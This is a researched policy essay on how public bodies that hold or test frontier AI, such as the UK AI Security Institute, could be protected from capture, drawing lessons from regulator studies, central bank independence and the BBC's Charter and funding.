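# Designing independence for public-interest institutions that hold frontier AI

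## What is a public-interest body that holds frontier AI, and what would make it independent?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, almost all of which are built by a handful of private companies. Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed institutions that would hold some of this capability for a public purpose, and a few countries have already created modest versions. A capability-holding body owns frontier models, owns the computers to train them, or has privileged access to companies' models. An oversight body tests, audits, licenses or sets standards for AI that others build. One institution can be both, and the clearest example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests companies' newest models.

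People would want to control a public-interest body that holds frontier AI. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital fix them or an intelligence service exploit them, and an unfavourable test result can embarrass the company that built the model. Central banks, public broadcasters, national laboratories and endowed institutions have faced similar pressure for decades and have developed legal and financial defences against it. Whether those defences would work here depends on what the body holds, who might want to control it and how.

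The general argument for creating such bodies is known as public AI. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, define it as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern, whether through a national agency, a public chatbot service or something like a lending library of models. They argue that officials who have built and run a model gain practical knowledge that they cannot get by regulating from a distance. Researchers could study the inside of large models, which companies keep closed, and citizens would have some say over how developers make them. Industries that had come to rely on one or two private suppliers would have an alternative. Vincent and colleagues raise the main doubt themselves, which is that a public model has to be good, or at least competitive with private ones, "or risk irrelevance". They reply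 that even a weaker model could build expertise in government and serve science. That is fair, but a weaker model would give the public no control over the systems that matter most.

### Three ways of holding capability

The most direct way to hold capability is to own model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has a copy can run the model. One public example is Apertus, a Swiss language model developed by two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Its developers publish the weights, the code and details of the training data under a licence that permits commercial use. They released version 1.5 in July 2026. Its uses include translating sensitive government documents for the canton of Ticino and searching years of parliamentary transcripts for a Basel newsroom (CSCS, 2026).

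Apertus is well behind the frontier, and Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A year after the launch, Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counted four million downloads but found that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) compares two versions of a city-information chatbot. Apertus 1.5 scored 59% on the firm's measure of matching answers and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 87%, though this was one firm's small test of one narrow task. Openness alone does not explain the gap, since other developers also release their weights and stay much closer to the frontier. On AISI's *Blog*, the institute's testers report that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight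 models, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

A body can also own compute, the chips and data centres on which AI is trained and run. The Swiss supercomputing centre operates Alps, the machine in Lugano that trained Apertus. The largest model in the first version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on up to 4,096 chips at a time. The centre also runs Apertus 1.5 as a service for Swiss academics. In the United States, the proposed National AI Research Resource would similarly offer researchers shared computing and data.

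Public compute of this kind can train a useful model, but frontier models take far more money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that is committed over many years, but no public research computer has a budget on that scale. Owning the computers also gives less control than it seems to. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, notes that a facility's owner may still depend on a supplier for software, updates, security practices and pricing, and that a model on domestic computers may need foreign chips.

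Privileged access is the remaining route, and it comes closest to the frontier. AISI owns none of the leading models, but it gets access to them that paying customers do not. Companies normally ship their models with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute, as a trusted testing partner, can switch these filters off to find out what a model can do. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings within a week, and by September it was reporting tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

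AISI, though, depends on companies for access to their models. An article from the think tank CEPA, by a Google Public Policy Fellow, lists agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share models before release, and notes that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. The agreements are voluntary, so AISI could lose access to some of the most powerful models in existence if a company changed its mind. Among these examples, then, the bodies working with models closer to the frontier have a less secure hold on them. Nobody can take Apertus away from the Swiss universities, or from anyone else who has downloaded it, but few people would have much reason to seize it.

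### Capture and its channels

Capture means a lasting shift of an institution's decisions from its public mission to the interests of a government, a military or a company. An institution is not captured just because it loses one argument with a minister or agrees with a company on one test. The possible captors want different things. A government may want reassuring findings before an election, or a national champion in place of a public service. A military or intelligence service may want the AI's capabilities for itself, and secrecy about them. A company may want lenient tests, public money or official approval of its product.

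They have six main channels of influence:

- Appointment and dismissal. Whoever picks the head of an institution, or can decline to renew the head's term, has a way to change its policy without giving an order. Many founding laws therefore include for-cause removal, a rule that an office-holder may be dismissed only for stated failings, such as misconduct, and not over policy. Such a rule does nothing at the end of a term. In Portugal the government chose not to reappoint Abel Mateus, chairman of the competition authority, after he had argued with ministers over his measures against former state-owned utilities. The case comes from the political scientists Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*
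- Money. A funder can cut a budget, delay it or attach conditions. Steen Gade resigned as head of Denmark's environment agency two years after a new government took office, believing that it wished to starve environmental work of funds.
- Legal orders. A state can command an institution to hand something over, keep it secret or stop work. Companies lack this power, though they can lobby for its use. A military can often obtain an order through its government.
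- Supply of compute and models. A chip maker, a cloud provider or an AI company can raise its price, withhold an update or end access. Governments can reach the same supplies through export controls.
- Staff. People bring loyalties from their last employer and may be thinking about the next one. AISI draws its roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Outside the senior leadership it pays at most £145,000 a year, and many of its researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Its interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.
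- Information. An institution that knows only what a company or ministry tells it can go wrong without anyone leaning on it. AISI's researchers, The New York Times reports, do not learn how companies train their top models. The institute in turn keeps much of its own research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether it has been too lenient.

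These facts about AISI show the channels through which it could be captured, though none is evidence that it has been. Most of these channels also exist in other public institutions, but the supply of compute and models matters much more in AI. A testing institute needs a company's permission to access an unreleased model, while a central bank can set its interest rate without asking commercial banks.

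### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection from outside control that a law, charter or contract gives an institution. Actual independence is how far the institution decides for itself in practice. For example, if a law gives the head of an agency a fixed six-year term but every head resigns within months of an election, the agency has formal independence on this point but very little actual independence.

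An agency can also be more independent in practice than it looks on paper. Hanretty and Koop note that drafters of laws in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers over agencies, but nobody expects ministers to use these powers except in an emergency. In other countries, politicians are used to ignoring legal provisions they find burdensome. The political science article *The independence of regulatory authorities* concludes that statutes shape an agency's autonomy without fully determining it.

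Protections are also hard to judge until someone challenges them. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about people who are supposed to be able to halt a dangerous AI system, call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact". Similarly, nobody can know how well a clause against dismissal works until a minister tries to remove someone in breach of it and a court or a parliament responds. Every AI institution is young, so most of the protections anyone can inspect today are formal.

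A second distinction is between goal independence, the freedom to choose one's own objective, and instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to pursue an objective set by others. The Bank of England has instrument independence. The government sets its inflation target, and the Bank decides what interest rate will meet it. An endowed foundation with a broad charter comes closer to goal independence, because its trustees can move from funding medicine to funding education without asking a minister.

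An AI testing institute would have instrument independence if its government told it to find out whether new models help computer criminals, then left it to pick the models, design the tests and publish the results. It would have goal independence if it could decide for itself that political persuasion was the more serious danger and move staff to work on it. The democratic case for letting elected politicians set the goal is obvious, but this arrangement works best when the goal is precise, like an inflation target. If the goal is only "security" or "the public interest", whoever interprets the phrase sets the goal, and a minister can redirect the institution while claiming to leave its methods alone.

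An agency's power is separate from its independence. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop object to treating an agency with more powers as more independent. An agency with many powers may use them as a minister wishes, and one with few may use them freely. AISI's inability to block a model's release limits its power but does not settle whether it reaches its findings independently.

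### How researchers score independence

Researchers first scored the formal independence of central banks, then adapted the method to other public bodies. They usually read an agency's founding law and answer a fixed list of questions about it. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, used this method to compare regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. The questions cover the terms, appointment and dismissal of the agency's head and board, the agency's relations with government and parliament, and its control over its money and organisation. Each answer is scored between 0 and 1. For example, an agency gets 1 if the law forbids reappointment, 0.5 if it allows one reappointment, and 0 if it allows more. The final score comes from averaging the answers.

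Hanretty and Koop found several faults in such indices. The weights are arbitrary, and so is the spacing of the points, since a second reappointment may do far less harm than the first. When a law doesn't mention dismissal, some researchers treat it as banning dismissal and others as permitting it. Most indices also assume that a head appointed by parliament is more independent than one appointed by the cabinet, though the cabinet often controls parliament.

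Their remedy was to let the data set the weights. They approached 502 regulatory organisations around the world, obtained answers from 175 agencies, and fitted a model from educational testing, in which an exam question is useful if strong students answer it better than weak ones. In place of students there are agencies, and in place of ability there is formal independence:

x*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

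Here θᵢ is the formal independence of agency i, which nobody observes directly. The parameter βⱼ measures how well legal provision j separates more independent agencies from less independent ones, αⱼ measures how demanding the provision is, and εᵢⱼ is random error. The higher x*ᵢⱼ is, the more protective the predicted answer.

The authors dropped four items that had no useful relation to the rest: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, whether the agency must report to the legislature, and whether it has sole charge of its field. Dropping the first two is surprising, because every index the authors knew of included the method of appointment. The concessions that distinguished the most protected agencies were long terms and full control over internal organisation. The source of funding carried very little weight because it helps little in predicting the other protections in an agency's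 statute, though it could still threaten the agency's independence.

### Does the law make a difference?

To test whether formal independence produces independence in practice, Hanretty and Koop needed a measure they could apply to many agencies, so they used the careers of chief executives. One indicator was turnover, calculated as one divided by the average number of years an agency's heads stayed. The other was political vulnerability, the share of changes of government after which the chief executive also changed within six months. They put both indicators on a common scale, averaged them and subtracted the result from one, so a higher figure means more independence. The data covered 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries, in seven sectors from competition to food safety.

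The measure captures cases like Greece's financial markets regulator, where the new government replaced the entire board and appointed a new chief executive after the 2004 election. Such clear cases are rare. More often, the head of an agency resigns before being dismissed. Most often, the government lets the head's term run out and appoints someone else.

After allowing for differences between countries, agencies with more formal independence also had more actual independence, but the effect was modest. A rise of one standard deviation in the formal score, a typical difference between agencies, came with a rise of about 0.2 in actual independence, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The rule of law in the country made a much larger difference. The published coefficients imply a gain of around 0.5 for a rise of one standard deviation, which is about the gap between Spain and the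 United Kingdom. Agencies were also more independent where more parties or institutions had to agree before politicians could act against them. By the paper's calculations, making the Greek regulator as independent as its German counterpart would require Greece to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator one of the three strongest statutes in the sample.

Even this modest effect is uncertain. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence, before allowing for national differences, is only 0.03, which is close to zero. One possible reason is that countries whose politics already restrain ministers see less need for strong legal protections, so the strongest statutes often appear where agencies are most exposed. The effect also weakens when the window for counting changes of chief executive after a new government takes office is nine or twelve months instead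 of six, and it then just misses even a lenient threshold for statistical significance. Careful drafting is still worthwhile, because a legislature can rewrite a statute in a year but cannot change a country's respect for law that quickly. For anyone designing an AI institution, the finding suggests that drafting alone will achieve little and that the choice of host country matters more than most of the clauses.

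The measure has two limitations that matter a great deal for AI. First, Hanretty and Koop measure only independence from politicians and deliberately leave out independence from the firms an agency regulates. Earlier research they discuss suggests that closeness to industry can strengthen an agency against ministers, so an institute controlled by an AI company could score very well. Second, a head who keeps the job for years by pleasing every minister would also look independent. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 executives who had served twelve years or more and found no sign of subservience, but this finding about European regulators may not hold for other bodies.

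Director turnover also reveals little about the other channels of capture. If a supplier cut off an institute's access to models, or a defence ministry became the main reader of its unpublished work, the director could still serve a full term and the score would not change. The vulnerability indicator also needs several changes of government before it is very informative, and AISI dates only from 2023.

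## Why do governments leave central banks alone, and when do they stop?

A central bank sets interest rates and controls the money supply, and politicians have good reasons to want a say in both. Lower interest rates make borrowing cheaper, which tends to raise employment for a while, and a government short of money can avoid unpopular taxes if its central bank will lend to it. Yet most countries have passed laws that keep ministers out of these decisions. Economists have studied the results since the 1980s, so there is far more evidence on central banks than on any AI institution.

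### Why a government would tie its own hands

The standard explanation comes from a model that the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983. In their model, a government that dislikes inflation still ends up with too much of it, because nobody believes its promises. In a common textbook version, the government tries to keep this loss as small as possible:

loss = π² + λ(y − ȳ − k)²

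Output depends on whether inflation takes people by surprise:

y = ȳ + a(π − πᵉ)

Here π is how far inflation is above its ideal level (in practice, a target such as 2%), and πᵉ is the value of π people expected when they agreed wages. Output is y, and its normal level is ȳ. The government would like output to be k above normal, perhaps because an election is coming. It gives output a weight of λ relative to inflation, and a is how much output rises for each point of surprise inflation. Surprise inflation raises output because wages are already agreed, so higher prices make it profitable to hire more workers.

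Suppose that λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 4, with inflation and output in percentage points. Four outcomes matter:

| People expect | Government delivers | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | normal | 8 |
| 0% | 1.33% | 1.33% above normal | 5.33 |
| 2% | 2% | normal | 12 |
| 2% | 0% | 2% below normal | 18 |

If the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it, breaking the promise cuts the loss from 8 to 5.33. Workers and firms see this temptation, so they don't believe the promise. They expect 2% inflation, the point at which the government no longer gains by adding more. Once they expect 2%, zero inflation would cause a recession, so the government delivers 2%.

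In the general case, substituting the output equation into the loss gives π² + λ[a(π − πᵉ) − k]². The government takes πᵉ as given and chooses the π that minimises this, which requires π + λa[a(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0. People forecast correctly, so πᵉ = π and the condition reduces to π = λak. This is the inflation bias. The country gets λak of extra inflation and no extra output. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, treat this bias as the foundation of the theoretical case for independence.

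In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government remedy this by handing the decision to a "conservative" central banker, meaning someone with a lower λ than society's. If the banker's λ is 0.1, the bias falls from 2% to 0.4%. The loss, measured with society's λ of 0.5, falls from 12 to 8.16, almost as low as if everyone had believed the original promise.

Rogoff's remedy lowers average inflation but deepens recessions when unexpected shocks hit the economy. Suppose that, after workers have agreed their wages, an oil shock hits that would reduce output by 3%. A banker with society's λ would accept one extra percentage point of inflation to limit the fall in output to 2%. The conservative banker would accept only 0.27 points, so output would fall by 2.7%.

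A more basic difficulty is that a government unable to keep a promise about inflation may not keep a promise to leave the central bank alone either. *Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen 1995) quotes the economist Bennett McCallum on this point. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti 1992) opens with a children's story on the same theme, in which Frog puts cookies in a box, ties it with string and leaves it on a high shelf, while Toad keeps pointing out that they can still get at the cookies.

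Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru (2023), in *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile*, go further and call independence a chimera. They argue that inflation also comes from wages, imports and public spending, which a central bank doesn't control, and that nobody has ever seen the contract between government and central bank that some theorists imagine. Their point about causes is fair, but the case for delegation requires only that interest rates affect inflation. As for the contract, New Zealand did write its central bank's goals into an agreement between the government and the bank. The objection about commitment is harder to dismiss, because a government can always escalate until it overrides legal protections. Those protections help only if they make interference slower, harder or more public.

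### The protections one by one

Top officials at the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the European Central Bank (ECB) serve long terms. The Fed's seven governors serve 14-year terms, one of which expires every two years, so a president who serves four years gets only two regular appointments, though early resignations often provide more. The Fed's chair serves a renewable four-year term in that role, so a chair who wants to stay on has a reason to please the president. Members of the ECB's executive board serve eight years and cannot be reappointed.

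For-cause removal is meant to protect these terms. The Federal Reserve Act lets a president remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the phrase. The ECB's statute lets only the EU's Court of Justice remove a member of the executive board, for serious misconduct or unfitness for the job, and only at the request of the ECB's own governing bodies. Congress could rewrite the Fed's protections by ordinary law, while changing the ECB's core protections would require every EU government to agree.

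Both banks have their own income. The Fed earns interest on the bonds it holds, pays its costs and passes any surplus to the Treasury, so Congress cannot cut off its funding through the annual budget. Even when the Fed made large losses after raising interest rates in 2022, it did not have to ask Congress for money. But a government in financial trouble may want the central bank to hand over more of its profits.

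A ban on lending to the government removes the most direct way of misusing a central bank. If a finance minister can borrow from the bank at will, the bank has to create money to meet the request, and its interest rate policy has little effect. The EU treaties forbid the ECB and national central banks to give governments overdrafts or buy new debt directly from them. American law likewise allows the Fed to buy federal debt only in the open market. Under these bans a government can't demand money from its central bank, but the bank can still choose to help by buying government bonds from investors, as the ECB and the Fed have both done on a huge scale.

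A narrow, published target makes it easier to see whether a central bank is doing its job. The EU treaties make price stability the ECB's primary objective, and the ECB defines it as 2% inflation. The Fed has to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, and adopted its own 2% target in 2012. Because the Fed has two goals, a president who wants lower interest rates can claim to be defending employment.

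Publishing individual votes protects central bank officials when their audience is the general public, but exposes them to retaliation when one government is watching. The Fed names the members of its rate-setting committee who vote for and against each decision. In September 2025, Stephen Miran, a new governor on leave from a White House job, was the only member to vote for a half-point cut, and the public could see that the others had refused. The ECB does not publish individual votes. Its council includes the heads of the national central banks, and a government could punish its own country's governor for an unwelcome vote.

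### Do independent central banks keep inflation lower?

Cukierman and colleagues scored central bank laws in 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, from 1950 to 1989. Their index runs from 0 to 1 and draws on 16 questions about each law. Limits on lending to the government carry half the weight. The governor's appointment, term and dismissal carry 20%, and policymaking powers and the bank's stated objectives carry 15% each.

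Industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. The published coefficient implies inflation about three percentage points lower under a law like West Germany's, which scored 0.69 for independence in the 1980s, than under one like Belgium's, which scored 0.17. Cukierman and colleagues found that the limits on lending to the government accounted for this result on their own, and that the rules on governors, policymaking and objectives added nothing significant. This addresses the concern that the relationship might be partly circular because the index gives credit for a legal commitment to price stability, which is a goal and not a form of independence.

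In developing countries the legal score had no detectable relationship with inflation, but how often the governor changed did predict it. In the 1980s the United States scored 0.48, averaged 5% inflation and changed governors once, while Turkey scored 0.46, averaged 41% inflation and changed governors four times. Argentina's law gave its governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, and the average governor lasted about 13 months. The legal score was almost unrelated to the turnover of chief executives, as with the regulators that Hanretty and Koop studied.

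Inflation could also cause fast turnover, since governments blame governors for it. Cukierman and colleagues compared decades and found that high turnover in one predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation predicted higher turnover. A central bank that loses control of prices also loses the reputation that would help it resist the government.

The best-known study of rich countries, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), plotted central bank independence, scored from 1 to 4 (most independent), against economic results in 16 countries from 1955 to 1988. West Germany and Switzerland both scored 4 and averaged about 3% inflation. Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5%, and New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so low inflation seemed to do little harm to either.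 But the study covered only 16 countries and did not control for other differences between them, so it cannot show that independence caused the low inflation.

Independence then spread widely. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) scores laws in 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 on 42 criteria. Its index covers items that older ones lacked, including staggered board terms and 12 questions about a bank's finances, such as who approves its budget and where its profits go. Of 370 reforms, 279 increased independence and 91 reduced it. The trend continued from 2016 onwards, with 35 increases and seven reductions, even as politicians became more critical of central banks.

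Measures of central banks' legal independence have improved, but they do not predict behaviour any better. Bolhuis and colleagues compared Romelli's scores with long-term inflation expectations in 28 economies and found no relationship. But expectations were close to target in countries that had never replaced a governor for political reasons, and more than two percentage points above target where such replacements were the norm.

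### Does something else explain both?

Posen argues that countries with independent central banks have low inflation because powerful people there dislike inflation. These people press for an independent central bank and defend it when it raises interest rates. Posen thinks the most likely group is the financial sector. Unexpected inflation hurts banks' share prices. Bankers also advise governments on monetary policy, supply candidates for governor and hire former central bank officials.

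To test this, Posen built an index of how effectively a country's financial sector can oppose inflation. A country scores higher if its banks can combine lending with securities or insurance business, which gives them common interests. It also scores higher if an agency other than the central bank supervises them, which gives them fewer reasons to fight the central bank. A federal system raises the score because it gives lobbyists more ways to influence policy, while a parliament split among many parties lowers it. In 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with inflation 1.3 percentage points lower and with noticeably more legal independence. Once Posen controlled for the index, legal independence had no significant relationship with inflation.

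The argument also explains why independence does not reduce the unemployment that comes with lowering inflation. If independence made promises of low inflation believable, people would lower their expectations sooner, and an independent central bank should bring inflation down with less unemployment. Posen cites several studies that found the opposite. Lowering inflation therefore still puts people out of work, and the bank needs others to defend it while that happens.

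Alesina and Summers saw part of the problem. They accept that Germany's memory of hyperinflation may have produced both a public hostile to inflation and an independent central bank. But they treat central bank laws as given because those laws hardly changed during the years in their study. This is a weak reply, because a law can stay the same for decades and still reflect the attitudes that keep inflation low.

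Posen's own evidence has similar weaknesses. The 68 observations come from only 17 countries, whose banking rules and constitutions change slowly. Federal countries may also differ from others in ways unrelated to bankers. Belgium is an awkward case because it had the highest score for financial opposition to inflation in the 1980s, yet Cukierman and colleagues gave its central bank law one of the lowest scores among industrial countries. Its inflation was only 5%, so a strong financial sector may have kept inflation down without a strong law.

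A better test follows the same country over time. Bolhuis and colleagues examined 132 changes of governor between 2000 and 2024. They counted a change as political if news reports showed, for example, that the government had forced the governor out over policy or installed an ally. Political changes can be subtle, as in India in 2016. Governors there had routinely received two-year extensions for two decades, but Raghuram Rajan left after three years and weeks of public attacks. After a political change was announced, interest rates fell, inflation rose and growth picked up for a time. Long-term inflation expectations rose by a percentage point over two years, but only when the new governor held unorthodox views.

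The classification depends on judgement and was made after the outcomes were known. Still, a country's bankers and voters change little between the month before a governor leaves and the month after, so their attitudes cannot easily explain the change in inflation. Political control of a central bank therefore seems to matter in itself. Posen's claim that a legal declaration is not enough still stands, because this evidence concerns who runs the bank rather than what the statute says.

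### How governments apply pressure

Governments don't usually need to change the law to influence a central bank. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* notes that changes to central bank statutes are uncommon, and that public pressure for lower interest rates is much more frequent. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) measured this pressure on 118 central banks using regular country reports from two business-information firms. About 10% of the banks faced pressure in an average year between 2010 and 2018, nearly always for looser policy.

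Binder found that legal independence and reported pressure were unrelated overall, though in poorer countries stronger laws went with slightly less pressure. Inflation was higher where governments applied pressure, but it had no such relationship with the legal scores. The method probably misses some of the worst cases, because a government that already controls its central bank has no need to pressure it, and country reports may then have no pressure to record.

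*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 to find their less public contacts with Fed officials. The schedules record more than 800 meetings and calls, 160 of them under Richard Nixon and six under Bill Clinton. A president may simply want advice in a recession, so the number of meetings is weak evidence of pressure by itself. Drechsel therefore starts from the second half of 1971, when Nixon wanted an economic boom before the 1972 election and met the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 34 times. Drechsel then uses a statistical model to identify other periods in which more contact came with lower interest rates and higher prices.

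By this estimate, half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade and does not raise output. Bolhuis and colleagues found a short-term gain in growth after political changes of governor, so it isn't settled whether pressure raises growth even briefly. The United States also stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, which might have caused some of the inflation. When Drechsel left out the data on meetings and modelled 1971 as a general inflation shock, prices rose only briefly. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave results similar to the original ones. The governors had 14-year terms and protection from removal without cause under both Nixon and Clinton, so these rules cannot explain why Nixon pressed so much harder than Clinton.

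Turkey shows what happens when a president repeatedly replaces the central bank's governor. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan holds that high interest rates cause inflation, the reverse of what nearly all economists believe. A 2018 decree gave him power to appoint the governor, and he dismissed three between July 2019 and March 2021. He removed the last of them, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the main interest rate to 19%, and the lira fell by as much as 15% when markets reopened. Ağbal's successor cut the rate to 14% by the end of 2021. Annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed a more conventional economic team, and the bank raised its rate to 50% within a year.

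American law gives a president much less power over the Fed, but Donald Trump has tested its limits. He spent much of 2025 demanding large rate cuts and threatening to dismiss the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell. In August he announced he was removing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over mortgage fraud allegations, which she denies. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas over his testimony about building renovations, and called this a pretext for pressuring the Fed on interest rates. In June the Supreme Court allowed Cook to stay in her post while her case continues, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's attempt to fire Fed's Lisa Cook*.

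The Fed cut rates three times in late 2025, but unemployment was rising, so the cuts are not good evidence that it gave in to political pressure. Such pressure can do damage even if officials resist it. Drechsel finds that it moves inflation expectations much more than an ordinary rate cut does, probably because people see it and draw conclusions about future policy.

### What made independence last

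Where central bank independence has lasted, it has had three supports outside the statute. The most basic is a measurable goal. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so a legislature can give the bank control of interest rates and still tell whether it is meeting its target. A governor can also point to the figures when refusing a government's request. This works only if nobody manipulates the figures. In 2013 and 2014, Venezuela's government pressed its central bank to alter or delay them.

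Central bank independence also depends on interference doing visible harm, and this protection is less secure. Prices respond slowly, and in Drechsel's estimates the full effect of political pressure takes years to build up, by which time the president may have left office. Investors often react faster, by selling the currency or demanding higher interest on government debt, which gives politicians a reason to hesitate. But the fall of the lira in March 2021 did not stop Erdoğan, who was able to continue interfering for another two years. Market reactions matter most when other people have the power to act on them, and Binder finds less pressure on central banks in countries with more checks and balances and stronger electoral competition.

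The remaining support is a powerful constituency, such as banks, bondholders or savers, that loses from inflation and will defend the central bank when high interest rates make it unpopular. This constituency can change sides. Posen describes how Brazil's banks adapted to decades of very high inflation by investing heavily in automation and branches, which gave them a stake in high inflation continuing. Posen argues that making the central bank independent by law will not bring down inflation in a country where this has happened.

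## What protects a public broadcaster from the government that sets its income?

Central banks like the Fed earn their own income, but a public broadcaster usually depends on a fee or grant that politicians set. The same politicians appear in its news programmes, so they have a reason to reward kind coverage and punish criticism. A broadcaster also can't defend its record with anything like the monthly inflation figures. Its goal is something like impartial news, so a minister who wants friendlier coverage can always claim to be correcting a bias.

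A public AI body would probably share both problems, and the BBC is an obvious model for the proposed British AI Corporation. Britain, Germany and the United States have each tried a different way to protect broadcasters.

### The BBC and its expiring Charter

The BBC operates under a Royal Charter, which ministers draft and the monarch grants. Parliament debates it, but ministers can replace it without an Act of Parliament. The current *BBC Charter*, which took effect in 2017, requires the corporation to be independent, particularly in its editorial and creative decisions, and bars board members from taking instructions from ministers. But the clause on independence is subject to the rest of the Charter, to a Framework Agreement with the government and to the general law.

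Ministers have used exceptions of this kind. In 1988 the home secretary relied on a clause in an earlier agreement to stop the BBC broadcasting the voices of people speaking for Sinn Féin and other Northern Irish organisations. The BBC obeyed but hired actors to read out their words. The ban lasted until 1994.

The government selects five of the 14 members of the BBC's board: the chair and one member each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Privy Council (2025), reappointing the member for Scotland, noted that these terms last at most four years and can be renewed once by the government. The prospect of a second term creates the same temptation for these members as for the Fed's chair. The BBC chooses the other nine members, including the director-general, who runs the corporation. Until 2017 the government appointed the whole governing body, as the culture secretary acknowledged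 in the *Oral statement to Parliament* that announced the reform.

A government can greatly influence a public broadcaster by choosing its chair. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher's government appointed Marmaduke Hussey, a newspaper executive, as chair of the BBC. Within months Hussey had forced out the director-general, Alasdair Milne, whose programmes had repeatedly angered ministers.

The chair's appointment caused trouble again under Boris Johnson. In *Decision Notice*, Heppinstall (2023) investigated how Richard Sharp, a former banker and Conservative donor, became chair in 2021. Before applying, Sharp had told Johnson that he wanted the job. He had also told Johnson about a plan to introduce the head of the civil service to a businessman who wanted to help with Johnson's personal finances. The interview panel heard about neither conversation, and Sharp resigned on the day the findings came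 out. None of this proves that Sharp changed any programme, but it doesn't help public confidence. The Media Reform Coalition (2026), a campaign group, cites a BBC survey in which only 43% of 872,000 respondents thought the corporation was effective at being independent from government.

Most of the BBC's money comes from the licence fee, which raised £3.8 billion in 2024/25. Households must pay the fee, now £180 a year, to watch live television or use the BBC's streaming service. *Britain's Story* (2025), the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's consultation paper that opened the current Charter review, argues that the BBC is more independent because the public pays it directly and because each funding settlement lasts several years. But ministers still set the fee, and they have used this power to move government costs onto the BBC.

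In October 2010 the government and the BBC took about a week to agree a six-year freeze in the licence fee. The BBC also took over the cost of the World Service, its international arm, which the Foreign Office had funded. In 2015 it agreed to pay for free licences for people over 75, at a cost of about £750 million a year. The government had created and financed this benefit. The BBC later limited the benefit to poorer pensioners and took much of the blame. The government froze the fee again for two years in 2022.

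The Media Reform Coalition puts the real-terms cut in the BBC's public income at 40% over 16 years. Ministers aren't responsible for all of the BBC's financial trouble, since 2.4 million fewer households have a licence than in 2017/18, mainly because people watch less live television. But ministers can shrink the corporation considerably without giving an editorial order or dismissing anyone.

### The current Charter review

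The BBC would cease to exist at midnight on 31 December 2027 if ministers did not replace its current Charter. Nobody expects that, but about once a decade the corporation has to negotiate its survival with people it reports on. The government accepts that a fixed end date creates uncertainty and may invite political interference, but argues that regular reviews hold the BBC to account and allow its duties to be updated as the media change. The government points out that the Bank of England has a permanent charter, but detailed legislation accompanies it.

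On 1 October 2026 a cross-party committee of MPs called for an end to political appointments to the BBC's board. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) urges the government and the BBC to use the review to make the broadcaster more independent "in fact and in perception". According to Demos' *Cross-party MPs back a stronger, more independent BBC* (2026), the MPs also want a permanent Charter, with formal public consultation every ten years instead of an expiry date.

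The think tank Demos would go further with a "public lock". Any change that threatened the BBC's future would need supermajorities in all four of the UK's legislatures and deliberation by a citizens' assembly. This would make it much harder for one government to rewrite the rules, but the UK Parliament cannot bind its successors. A later majority could repeal the lock by ordinary law, though it would have to do so in public.

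The Media Reform Coalition objects that the MPs' plan leaves the BBC's income wholly under political control. This is the plan's main weakness, because even a board that ministers did not choose would have to ask them for money.

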